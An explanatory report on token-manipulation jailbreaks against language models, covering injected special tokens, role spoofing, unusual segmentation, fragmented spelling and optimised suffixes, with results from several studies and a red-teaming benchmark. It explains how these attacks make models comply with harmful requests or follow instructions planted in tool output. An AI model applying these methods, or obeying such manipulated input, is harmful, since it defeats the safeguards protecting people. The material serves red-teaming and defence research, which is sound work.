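# Token-manipulation jailbreaks in AI providers' red-teaming: coverage, measurement and model hardening

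## How prompts become tokens, and what a provider's red team tests

A large language model is a program that continues text. Providers, the companies that offer such models, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give that help anyway. Many jailbreaks work through the prompt's meaning. Token-manipulation jailbreaks work on its tokens, the units into which software splits the prompt before the model processes it. They change tokens or add ones that don't belong, while keeping the meaning of the request recoverable. In *Virtual Context*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024) recommended that providers add one such method to their red-teaming, the testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail as an adversary would. How a provider could do this depends on how prompts reach the model and which steps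 in that process its testers can access.

### From typed text to tokens

A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model receives it. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. The designers split a large body of text into single bytes (for English, one byte is one character), merge the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeat. To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order they were learned, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

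Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follows a harmless question through the rest of the process: "How many helicopters can a human eat in one sitting?" The product stores the question as a message with the role "user". If the developer has written standing instructions (in this example, to answer in the style of a pirate), they go first, as a message with the role "system". The chat template, which is a fixed layout, then turns the list of messages into one sequence. It marks the structure with special tokens, which are reserved for this purpose and carry no ordinary text. Each message is written as an opening token, the name of the role, the text, and a closing token. After the user's message, the sequence ends with one more opening token and the word "assistant".

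From there, the model produces one token at a time until it reaches the closing marker, and the software converts the tokens back into text. In Lambert's example, the answer is six helicopters. If the user asks a follow-up question, the software applies the template to the whole conversation again, with the new message at the end.

Every model of this type continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who run open models. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different special-token sequences for the same role in different model families. A test built around one family's markers therefore needs rebuilding for another. Some providers supply the software that turns role-labelled messages into tokens, as OpenAI does with the renderer it publishes for its gpt-oss models.

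### How a model tells speakers apart

In the standard design, the model receives only the token sequence. No separate channel identifies the sender, so the special tokens are the only reliable evidence of who wrote what. The model needs that evidence to apply the instruction hierarchy, an order of authority that providers train it to follow. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or email that the model reads.

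This works only if users cannot write the markers themselves. Mistral's *Control Tokens* explains that the French AI company's first tokeniser wrote its markers as ordinary text. A user could type the same characters into a message and break the template. Mistral's later tokenisers give each marker an identification number with no text form, so nothing a user types can turn into one. Some encoding software undoes that protection. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about tokenisers that convert marker text in the input into real special tokens. Karpathy likened the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them.

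A correctly built tokeniser splits a typed imitation of a marker into several ordinary tokens, so a model could identify the role by finding the most recent real special token and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network could apply this rule, but they found that the large commercial models they tested do not reliably follow it. In their own test environment, they placed text in a tool's output and formatted it to look like a message from the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted task in 72.5% of cases, and every other model did so in more than 95%. Two features of the test limit what it shows about jailbreaks. The planted tasks were ordinary ones, such as forwarding an email, so the results show how often models mistook tool output for a user's message, but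 not whether they would give help they normally refuse. The researchers also let the attacker insert any characters, without the filtering that a real product might apply.

They attribute this to the training data, where all the cues agree. A message from a user has user markers around it and also sounds like a user. A model that relies on style therefore does as well in training as one that relies on markers, and nothing in training favors the rule that would hold up against an adversary.

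Measurements inside models fit this account. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. They wrapped all of one short conversation in the markers for user text. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. Position can also mislead a model. The fine-tuned models in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) treated only the tokens closest to the start of the text as privileged system instructions. Systems are designed so that special tokens determine who is speaking, but the models that researchers have examined follow those tokens only partly.

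### Four families of token manipulation

The methods fall into four families, which differ in what they do to the token sequence.

- Injected special tokens are structural markers, or text that imitates them, in a place where only ordinary text belongs. The model may then treat part of the attacker's text as a message from someone else, or as its own earlier output.
- Unusual segmentation leaves every character of a request in place and changes only where the token boundaries fall. The model receives a sequence that its tokeniser would never produce for that text.
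- Character-level changes alter the text slightly, with odd capitals, stray spaces or digits in place of letters. The tokeniser then splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, an effect known as fragmentation.
- An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds and appends to a request because it makes a compliant answer more probable. It often looks like gibberish, since the program picks tokens for their effect on the model.

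Unusual segmentation is possible because the same text can be split into tokens in many valid ways. The word "cat" can be a single token, a "c" followed by "at", or three separate letters, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Zheng and colleagues tested three mid-sized open models on 20 benchmarks and found that they kept most of their normal performance on splits they had never met in training. With randomly chosen splits, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4%, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. With every word broken into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The stronger models kept more of their performance, which suggests (on only three models) that this family of attacks does not become less effective simply because models improve.

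A model can read such text and still fail to refuse it. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) attributes this to the order of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns language from an enormous body of text, gives it a broad ability to handle odd input. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, so the model can understand a strangely split request without having learned to refuse it.

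Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, make the same argument about fragmentation and looked for the gap in safety-training data. They scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets and found no intentionally fragmented prompts. This is decent evidence that the datasets lack heavily altered text, but the scanner could have missed lighter alterations, because it caught every artificial test case with ten or more inserted spaces but only 30% of those with three. The public datasets are also a stand-in for providers' own training data, which outsiders cannot see. The five model families they tested could complete between 30% and 60% of fragmented safety-related words, which may be enough to understand a prompt when the rest of the sentence is clear.

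Other jailbreaks rely on meaning. In a role-play jailbreak, the user invents a scene in which the forbidden answer seems justified. In gradual escalation, the user starts with an innocent question and goes a little further with each turn. Either can still work after a complete rewording because the persuasion lies in the content, whereas a token manipulation depends on exact characters or boundaries and may stop working after a small edit. Edelman and colleagues also distinguish invented scenarios from forged speaker markers. The attacker uses an invented scenario to try to make the model disregard its order of authority, while a forged marker leaves that order intact and attributes the attacker's words to a more trusted speaker.

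Attackers can combine the two routes. Zhou and colleagues designed their method mainly to be added to existing jailbreaks, some of which rely on elaborate fictional settings. A red team that tests token manipulations only on bare requests will miss those combinations.

### The layers of a deployed service

Users of a commercial service always interact with other components as well as the model. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) lists retrieval systems, filters and error correction among these components, and concludes that red-teaming has to cover the whole application. Four layers matter for token manipulations.

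The first layer is input handling, the software that receives the text, removes or neutralises certain characters, applies the chat template and runs the tokeniser. This layer should stop real special tokens typed by a user. It should also stop unusual segmentation. *Adversarial Tokenization* names re-tokenising all inputs as the obvious defence, and a service that accepts only text already does this, since its tokeniser has one standard split for each string. Misspelt words and optimised suffixes are legitimate text, so they pass through unless the provider normalises spelling or filters out nonsense.

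The next layer is the trained model, whose refusals depend on what its safety training covered. Fragmented words, imitated markers and optimised suffixes all target it.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen prompts or responses and can block them. A classifier that screens prompts may struggle with fragmented words as the main model does, particularly if it was trained only on clean text. Screening responses looks easier. Zheng and colleagues observed that models answer in normally tokenised text even when the prompt is segmented unusually, so an output classifier will usually have ordinary prose to judge. Providers can also monitor the model's internal activity. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses simple classifiers on this activity to flag injected instructions for its model Claude Opus 5.

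Account monitoring tracks patterns across many requests and lets the provider restrict or close an account. It is more useful against some of the four families than others. Li and colleagues allowed up to 200 altered versions of each harmful request in their tests of character-level changes. If one customer sent 200 near-identical prompts and most were refused, the pattern should stand out. An attack that injects a special token, however, may need only one attempt. If an attacker optimises a suffix on another model, using private hardware, the provider has no record of it until the attacker uses it.

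### Who tests, and with what access

Red-teaming takes its name from American military exercises of the 1960s, in which one team played the Soviet Union. Verma and colleagues liken running a benchmark to running a fixed set of software regression tests, and red-teaming to finding a new bug and writing the test for it. A provider can use its own staff, outside experts under contract, and automated tests that generate and score thousands of prompts. Staff can in principle work at any level of the system, outside experts are limited to the access the provider grants them, and an automated test runs at the level where an engineer connects it.

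The levels of access differ sharply in which token manipulations they allow:

| Access | What the tester can do | Token manipulations within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Type text and read replies, with every layer active | Character-level changes, imitated markers, suffixes prepared on another model |
| Raw interface | Send requests by program, write the system message, sometimes see token probabilities | The same, in volume and with better feedback |
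| Tokeniser | See how each word splits and which special tokens the model uses | The same, aimed at particular words and markers |
| Weights | Run the model directly, feed it any token sequence, compute gradients | All four families, including real special tokens and chosen segmentations |

The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has them can bypass the tokeniser and give the model any token sequence they choose, which is how researchers study unusual segmentation. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output and so help guide the search for a suffix. Zhou and colleagues estimate that such a search takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the model in each direction. A tester without the weights can run the search on a similar open model, but the resulting suffix may not work on the target model.

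Knowledge of the tokeniser matters most for attacks that inject special tokens. Anyone can look up an open model's special tokens in its published files, but a closed model's are harder to learn, as Zhou and colleagues concede. A provider's own staff already know them, so they can test these attacks without first having to work out the tokens, as an outsider would.

Tests at each level of access also miss something. If an attack fails against the finished product, the tester may not learn whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it, and a later change to the classifier could let the attack through. An attack that succeeds against the bare weights may be impossible to deliver through a text box. A provider that sells access to a hosted model therefore needs to test both the complete service and the model alone, to see how much protection the other layers add. A provider that publishes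 its weights has less choice about what to test, because attackers can then use all four families of attack and switch off every layer except the model. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance for unusual segmentation varies by language, so English results at any level of access may not hold in other languages.

A provider that follows the recommendation to test token manipulations has to decide which of the four families to include, at which level of access, and whether to test them alone or combined with jailbreaks that rely on meaning. It also has to decide how many requests, languages, model versions and attempts per request to cover before a failure to break the system counts as evidence of safety. When a manipulation breaks the system, the provider has to decide how to respond, for example by retraining the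 model, repairing the input handling, adding a classifier or leaving things as they are.

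## What controlled experiments show about token manipulation

The recommendation that providers test token manipulations comes from one experiment, published in 2024. In Virtual Context, the attacker sends an ordinary message containing the special token that separates a user's text from the model's reply, followed by the first words of a compliant answer. A model that accepts the token treats those words as the start of its own reply and continues from them. Zhou and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that models are much more likely to comply when their replies open with an agreeable phrase.

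The experiment tested four existing jailbreaks on five models, with and without the addition, using 104 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open models Vicuna-13B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B. GCG appends an optimised suffix, AutoDAN evolves a prompt by mutation and selection, PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request for up to 20 rounds, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested fictional scenes.

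The researchers scored the replies in three ways. They counted an attempt as a success if the reply contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. They had GPT-4 rate the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. They also counted how many replies opened with the kind of agreement that the attacker had planted. These are the averages over the five models for the first two measures:

| Existing attack | Success rate alone | Success rate with Virtual Context | Harm score alone | Harm score with Virtual Context |
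|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 10% | 65% | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| AutoDAN | 38% | 75% | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| DeepInception | 56% | 74% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| PAIR | 29% | 69% | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Zhou and colleagues put the gain at about 40%, which is fair as an average over the four attacks (37 percentage points), but individual results vary widely. With GCG on GPT-4, the success rate rose from 0 to 74%. With DeepInception, it fell from 90% to 67% on GPT-3.5 and from 77% to 60% on Vicuna. The other 18 pairings of attack and model showed gains, some of only a few points. The researchers suspect that DeepInception's long templates distract the model from the marker, and that small disturbances easily disrupt a hand-written template.

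The harm scores are less alarming than the success rates. Adding Virtual Context to AutoDAN nearly doubled the average success rate but did not change the average harm score. On Vicuna, the success rate for that pairing rose from 47% to 52% while the harm score halved, from 4.2 to 2.1. The success rate is a crude measure because it depends on a list of refusal phrases. A vague or irrelevant reply counts as a success if it contains none of them, and a harmful reply counts as a refusal if it happens to include "never" or "is not", which are both on the list. A provider that used this measure could easily report a more effective attack when the replies merely contained fewer of the listed phrases.

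### What the closed models received

Zhou and colleagues did not know which special tokens GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used. They sent both models the special tokens declared for GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, without confirming that these were compatible. They also did not establish how OpenAI's interface encoded what they sent. A correctly built tokeniser treats typed imitations of special tokens as ordinary text. If OpenAI's interface did this, GPT-4 never received a special token.

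The third measure gives some reason to suspect this. On Llama-2, whose markers are public, between 71% and 100% of replies opened with the planted agreement, depending on the attack. With GCG on GPT-4, only 7% did, though 74% of attempts counted as successes. With AutoDAN on GPT-4, the success rate rose from 19% to 84%, but no replies opened with the planted agreement.

Those prompts did change GPT-4's behaviour, since the harm score with GCG rose from 1.0 to almost 4, but special tokens may not be the reason. The sample prompt that Zhou and colleagues published also alters the spacing between the letters of the request, which is itself a character-level manipulation. They acknowledge that the spacing improves results and maintain that the planted reply is the core of the method, but they don't report results for the two parts separately. Planted agreement might also sway a model as plain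 text, without special tokens. The GPT-4 figures are therefore decent evidence that a combined prompt worked in 2024, but weak evidence about the effect of special tokens.

A provider can settle this question for its own model with fairly little effort by inspecting the exact token sequence that reached the model and testing a real marker, a typed imitation and altered spacing one at a time.

*MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Virtual Context on hosted services and found that it was less effective there than reported, partly because platforms wrap each user message in their own template and may screen it first.

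Zhou and colleagues examined one kind of marker and acknowledge that they did not test defences comprehensively. Their results support adding special tokens to the list of things to test, especially for models with public weights, but offer little guidance on how much testing to do.

### GCG as a baseline

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) dates from 2023 and is the usual baseline for optimised suffixes. It had the most striking gain in the Virtual Context results, but from a very low base. Zhou and colleagues optimised the suffixes on Llama-2 and reused them on the other models, so the 0% on GPT-4 reflects how poorly they transferred. They also found that a suffix tuned for one harmful request generally failed on others.

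Newer models seem no easier to attack with suffixes tuned on another model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Researchers tuned suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Larger Qwen models followed the hidden instructions in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in fewer than 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in up to 7.7%. The tests do not measure how often the models would answer harmful requests.

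Poor transfer protects a provider from outsiders who lack its weights, but a suffix optimised directly on the provider's own model might still work. The provider's staff can test this, but most attackers can't unless the weights leak or the provider publishes them.

### Changing only the token boundaries

Virtual Context adds words to the prompt, so it is hard to tell which part of the change matters. The experiments in *Adversarial Tokenization* avoid this problem because unusual segmentation leaves the text of the request unchanged. The researchers used 665 harmful requests: all 520 from AdvBench, 100 from a second public set and 45 from a third. They tested these requests on three small open models: Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, in a model), Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

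For each attack on each request they generated 32 replies. A judge, here the model GPT-4o-mini, rated the harm in each reply on a five-point scale, and only the top rating counted as a success. This is much stricter than a list of refusal phrases, so the percentages are not comparable with those for Virtual Context. On the AdvBench requests, the share of attempts that succeeded was:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
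|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GCG | 7.2% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| AutoDAN | 3.4% | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Unusual segmentation | 23.7% | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN with unusual segmentation | 6.2% | 43.5% | 55.1% |

Segmentation alone raised the success rate on all three models. Since the text was identical, the token boundaries must have caused the difference, which makes this the cleanest result in the literature on whether refusals depend on tokenisation. The effect varied widely between models. On the set of 100 requests, unusual segmentation succeeded in 39% of attempts on Llama 3 and 1.4% on Gemma 2.

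No attack was the most effective on every model, and combining two attacks did not reliably help. On OLMo 2, adding unusual segmentation to AutoDAN tripled its success rate. On Llama 3, the combination did far worse than segmentation alone. The researchers suggest that Llama 3's safety training, on purpose or by accident, covered known jailbreaks such as AutoDAN. If so, adding AutoDAN would have made the model more likely to refuse. DeepInception's losses in the Virtual Context experiment are another case of two attacks interfering. A red team that tests only combinations could therefore miss a weakness that token manipulation alone would expose.

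The researchers also tested one harmful request with segmentations increasingly far from the standard one. Llama 3's compliance rose at first and then fell. Their explanation is that a small departure disrupts the refusal while the model can still understand the text, but an extreme one also destroys the meaning. OLMo 2, which retained more of the meaning, became more compliant as the segmentation moved further from the standard. Results from one request are only illustrative, but they fit the general account that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining does.

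They then tested whether two safeguard classifiers would catch the same requests. LlamaGuard missed 3% of the AdvBench requests in plain form and 16% with unusual segmentation. ShieldGemma missed 53% in plain form and 63% with unusual segmentation, but this increase is weak evidence about segmentation because the classifier already missed more than half of the plain requests.

The researchers also applied each attack to 100 harmless questions and tested LlamaGuard on them. The average probability it gave that the content was unsafe was 2% for the plain questions, 57% with GCG suffixes attached, 95% with a set of fixed deceptive templates, and only 3% with unusual segmentation. LlamaGuard seems to have learned to rate text as unsafe when it looks like a common jailbreak, whether or not the question inside is harmful. Unusual segmentation doesn't look like a common jailbreak. On harmful questions,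 it lowered LlamaGuard's average probability of "unsafe" from 91% to 84%.

A chat service that accepts only text is not exposed to this attack. The results matter more for providers that publish weights, and for any internal system that passes tokens between components without converting them back to text.

### Measuring a refusal by its first word

Attackers can enter character-level changes through a text box, so these changes matter to every provider. Li and colleagues tried to explain why they work, which required a more sensitive measure than counting refusals.

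At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Li and colleagues listed some tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and some that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The logit gap compares the strongest candidate from each list at the first position of the reply:

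*gap = highest logit among the refusal tokens − highest logit among the compliance tokens*

A positive gap means that the model leans towards refusing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plainly worded harmful request gives "Sorry" a logit of 14, "Unfortunately" 11, "Sure" 9 and "Here" 7. The gap is 14 − 9 = 5. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so under standard sampling "Sorry" is about 148 times as probable as "Sure" (*e* to the power 5). If misspelling a word in the request changes the logits to 8 for "Sorry", 6 for "Unfortunately", 10 for "Sure" and 7 for "Here", the gap becomes 8 − 10 = −2, and "Sure" is about seven times as probable as "Sorry".

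A red team with access to logits can compute the measure in a single pass through the model, without a judge. The measure also detects weakening before it leads to a failure. If a change cut the gap from 20 to 3, the model would still refuse, so a test that only records refusals would show no difference.

The gap still measures only the opening word, and a reply can begin "Here is why I can't help with that", or with a word on neither list. Li and colleagues checked the gap against actual behaviour on four models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. In the pooled results, a randomly chosen refused request had a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 98% for Llama-3.1-8B but only 66% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Because the results vary this much between models, a provider would have to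 run this check on its own model before relying on the gap.

### From a reversed signal to a harmful answer

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues altered 50 HarmBench requests by adding spaces inside words. A program chose where the spaces went so as to lower the gap. The researchers then had a judge, Gemini Flash 2.5, rate the replies from four of the five models in cases where the gap had reversed:

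| Model | Requests with a positive gap at first | Gap reversed | Reply fully harmful | Reply partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49 | 41 (84%) | not rated | not rated |
| Qwen-3-4B | 49 | 42 (86%) | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 46 (92%) | 12 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 39 (80%) | 10 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 41 (100%) | 5 | 11 |

The reversal rates, from 80% to 100%, show that the refusal signal is fragile in all five model families. They don't measure how often an ordinary misspelling would reverse it, because the program searched for the most damaging positions. On Qwen-3-4B, spaces in random positions reversed the gap for 29% of requests, compared with 86% for the chosen positions.

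The judge rated 167 replies and found harmful content in 80 of them (48%). Thirty replies (18%) were fully harmful and 50 (30%) were partly harmful, meaning the model answered part of the request or added heavy caveats. Before the alterations, the four models had leaned towards refusing 189 requests. The manipulation produced a fully harmful reply to about 16% of those requests and an at least partly harmful reply to about 42%.

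Even these figures are rough. The judge read only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it could have missed a later refusal or later harmful detail. When Li and colleagues compared three judge models on another set of replies from the same project, the judges agreed on about 79% of labels. The success rates they gave the same model differed by up to 18 percentage points, and no human checked the labels.

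The signal is an especially poor predictor of harm for Qwen-3-4B. Its gap reversed on 86% of requests, but only three replies were fully harmful. In a separate test on the same model, Li and colleagues applied seven kinds of character-level change to 200 requests, and each kind produced between one and six fully harmful replies. The model can evidently still withhold help after its first word has gone wrong. A reversed gap gives a provider good reason to look closely at a request, but it would be a mistake to report it as a successful jailbreak.

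### Whether fragmentation is the cause

The results so far show that altered spelling weakens refusals. Li and colleagues attribute this to words that signal danger being split into fragments that safety training did not cover. They tested this explanation in several ways, with varying success.

The most direct controlled experiment altered one word at a time, either a safety word or a neutral word, in 200 requests. It allowed up to 200 attempts per request, a form of Best-of-N sampling, in which an attacker keeps trying random variations. On Llama-3.1-8B, altering the safety word got past the refusal on 41% of requests, compared with 13% for a neutral word. Altering the safety word worked more often on all six models in this test, by 16 to 28 percentage points.

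But that count relied on refusal phrases. When a judge model assessed whether the replies were harmful, altering safety words kept its advantage on four of the six models. Mistral-7B showed no difference, and on Qwen-2.5-72B, the one large model in the study, altering a neutral word worked slightly better. Even by the phrase count, altering neutral words succeeded 58% of the time on Mistral-7B. Breaking up safety words explains part of the effect, and repeated random attempts must explain some of the rest.

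A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion as the phrase counts. The researchers made about 520,000 single-character replacements in their HarmBench requests, one at a time, across four models. Every replacement changed the token sequence, but only 13% to 25% of them, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than one point. The sensitive positions were mostly in safety words, which a separate model had labelled without reference to the gap. So an unfamiliar token sequence is not enough by itself to disrupt the refusal, and it matters which word the sequence falls in.

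The experiments also included unusual Unicode characters that alter the tokenisation without splitting the safety words. These moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for ordinary added spaces. The theory predicts a smaller shift for the Unicode characters, but the comparison comes from Qwen-3-4B alone, and both averages are tiny compared with the starting gap of 23 in one of the paper's examples on that model.

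#### Looking inside the models

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the result of the one before. Li and colleagues estimated how much each layer pushes the first word of the response towards refusal or compliance. Most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few in the last 30% pushed harder towards refusal. In Qwen-3-4B, one late layer outweighed all the opposing layers combined. The method accounted for only 65% to 87% of the gap, but the results suggest that refusals are easy to disrupt because they depend on a few layers outweighing many.

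The researchers used activation patching to test for cause. For each of 20 requests per model, they ran the fragmented version through the model, replaced the internal activity after one layer with the activity recorded from the clean version, and measured how much of the original gap came back. If a replacement restores the refusal, the information lost by that point must have mattered.

Replacing the activity at the most effective single layer restored 38% of the gap in Qwen-3-4B, 30% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B and 20% in Mistral-7B, with margins of error of around 20 points on all four. In Gemma-3-4B, replacing the activity at the final layer restored more than the whole gap, which the researchers attribute to interactions between layers. They describe the weakness as concentrated in Qwen and Gemma and distributed in Llama and Mistral, but they rightly treat this as a description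 of five models rather than a general rule, because the margins are too wide to support one.

Their claim that the patching traces the disrupted signal to the last 30% of layers is harder to accept, because in four of the five models the layer with the largest effect comes earlier, such as layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B and layer 9 of 32 in Mistral-7B. One reading that fits both sets of results is that late layers produce the refusal, but the damage happens in earlier layers and reaches the late ones as missing information. A provider could not tell from this evidence which layers to monitor or repair.

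#### The missing training examples

The remaining link is the training data. Li and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, which had gone through pretraining but no safety training. On plain harmful requests, the base versions had average gaps between 1.6 and 2.6, and the finished models had gaps between 9.0 and 15.7. Later training therefore creates most of the refusal signal. The researchers conclude that a general weakness of rare tokens in pretraining can't be the cause. This goes a little too far, because the comparison used only clean text. Safety training may still fail to reach the fragments partly because pretraining gave them weak associations.

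Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 public training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails and found no intentionally fragmented prompts. Their scanner almost always caught heavy alterations, so finding none makes a true rate of these above about one in 10,000 unlikely. It was less reliable for lighter alterations, detecting only 53% of those with six added spaces, so the public data could contain some lightly altered prompts. Li and colleagues argue that the alterations their scanner tends to miss don't matter because the attacks that reliably reverse the gap add ten or more spaces, but one of their own examples reversed it with eight.

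The absence of such examples is also only correlated with the loss of refusals. Nearly every public dataset lacks thousands of things, most of them without harm. The proper test is to add fragmented prompts to the training data and see whether refusals recover, and the same researchers' retraining experiments had mixed results. The explanation is plausible and better supported than its rivals, mainly because of the single-word and single-character experiments, but it has not yet been shown to be the cause.

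### From small open models to a provider's own

Nearly all the evidence on segmentation and fragmentation comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model can probably decipher more fragments, which makes it better able both to answer a garbled request and to recognise it as harmful, so larger models could be either more or less vulnerable. Li and colleagues tested a single 72-billion-parameter model, which is not enough to settle the question, and they used only English requests.

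The evidence is also incomplete for models that write out private reasoning before they answer, as many now do. The logit gap is based on the assumption that the first word reveals the decision. When Li and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen-3-4B, the success rate of their attacks on 200 requests fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. The model often corrected the garbled words in its reasoning and then refused. A provider of a reasoning model would want to measure refusal at the start of the answer, after the reasoning, because the model may not have decided before then.

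Public datasets are an even weaker guide to commercial models than small models are, because providers may have added altered spellings to their own safety training years ago or filtered them out as noise. Experiments on model weights alone also omit the other layers of a commercial service.

These are mostly limits on what outsiders can know. A provider has its own weights and training data, so it can repeat the useful parts of this work. It can scan its safety data with a detector that also catches light alterations, and it can measure the logit gap on clean and fragmented versions of the same requests, with neutral-word changes as a control. Wherever the gap reverses, a judge can read the full replies. If the gap persists under fragmentation on the provider's model, the results from small open models are a poor reason to spend heavily on fragmentation tests. If the gap collapses and the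 replies turn harmful, the provider has found a weakness in the trained model and can test whether the rest of the service stops the same requests.

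## What standardised test suites cover

A provider that tests only the weaknesses its own staff think of will miss others, and it can't compare its results with anyone else's. Standardised test suites address both problems by turning a list of techniques into a fixed procedure. A suite starts with a taxonomy of known techniques and rules for combining them. It also needs a set of harmful requests to apply the techniques to, a judge to decide which replies give harmful help, and a pass mark that sets how many lapses count as a failure. A model can earn a good score because its safeguards are strong, or because one of these parts was too weak to expose its flaws.

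### How FAR.AI assembles its attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0, which defines a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026; second version 5 August) sets out the standard and measures four leading models against it.

Their taxonomy contains 67 techniques, which play four different roles:

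- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example as a missing passage in an invented document.
- 21 augmentations add pressure without carrying the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change the form of the content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the tester sends after the model's first reply.

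FAR.AI took most of the techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. Its researchers usually rewrote public techniques instead of copying them, because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

Each test attack combines one core strategy with any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. The limit is one transformation because several in a row tend to produce text the model can't read. These rules still allow more than 100 million attacks. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 on each model. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, leaving out techniques that seemed unlikely to work.

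The random sample is large enough to reveal a common weakness but not a rare one. If transformations are equally likely, any particular pairing of a core strategy with a transformation should appear only two or three times in 1,000 attacks, so a safeguard that fails only against one pairing could easily pass the test.

Every attack in the suite is static, meaning that the tester does not adjust it to the model's responses. The researchers left out methods that search against a live model because running them on so many attacks and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

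### The requests and the judge

The 360 harmful requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly, and the rest are technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same information often has industrial uses.

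To check that the models normally refuse these requests, the researchers sent each one ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Successes in the main test therefore come almost entirely from the attacks.

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each reply on how fully it complies, whether it addresses the original request, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contains. A reply has to reach the threshold on all three.

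Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the judge. The judge's labels matched theirs on 89% of the replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. The true miss rate may be higher, because the researchers re-examined only the replies on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, so corrections could only improve the judge's figures. Before this review, the miss rate was 28.5%.

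### The pass mark

An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. (The report elsewhere says "greater than 75%", which would require one more success out of 72.) To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were then tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full 72.

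The judge's misses make the 75% mark harder to reach. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on the same assumption. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because an older model, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. But the counts of universal jailbreaks are still more likely to be too low than too high.

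The judge's miss rate is unknown for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hand-labelled sample included none of their replies. The sample did include 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a jailbreak according to the final labels, so they can't be used to estimate a miss rate either.

### Results for four models

Timm and colleagues tested the models in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, through the interfaces that providers offer to software developers:

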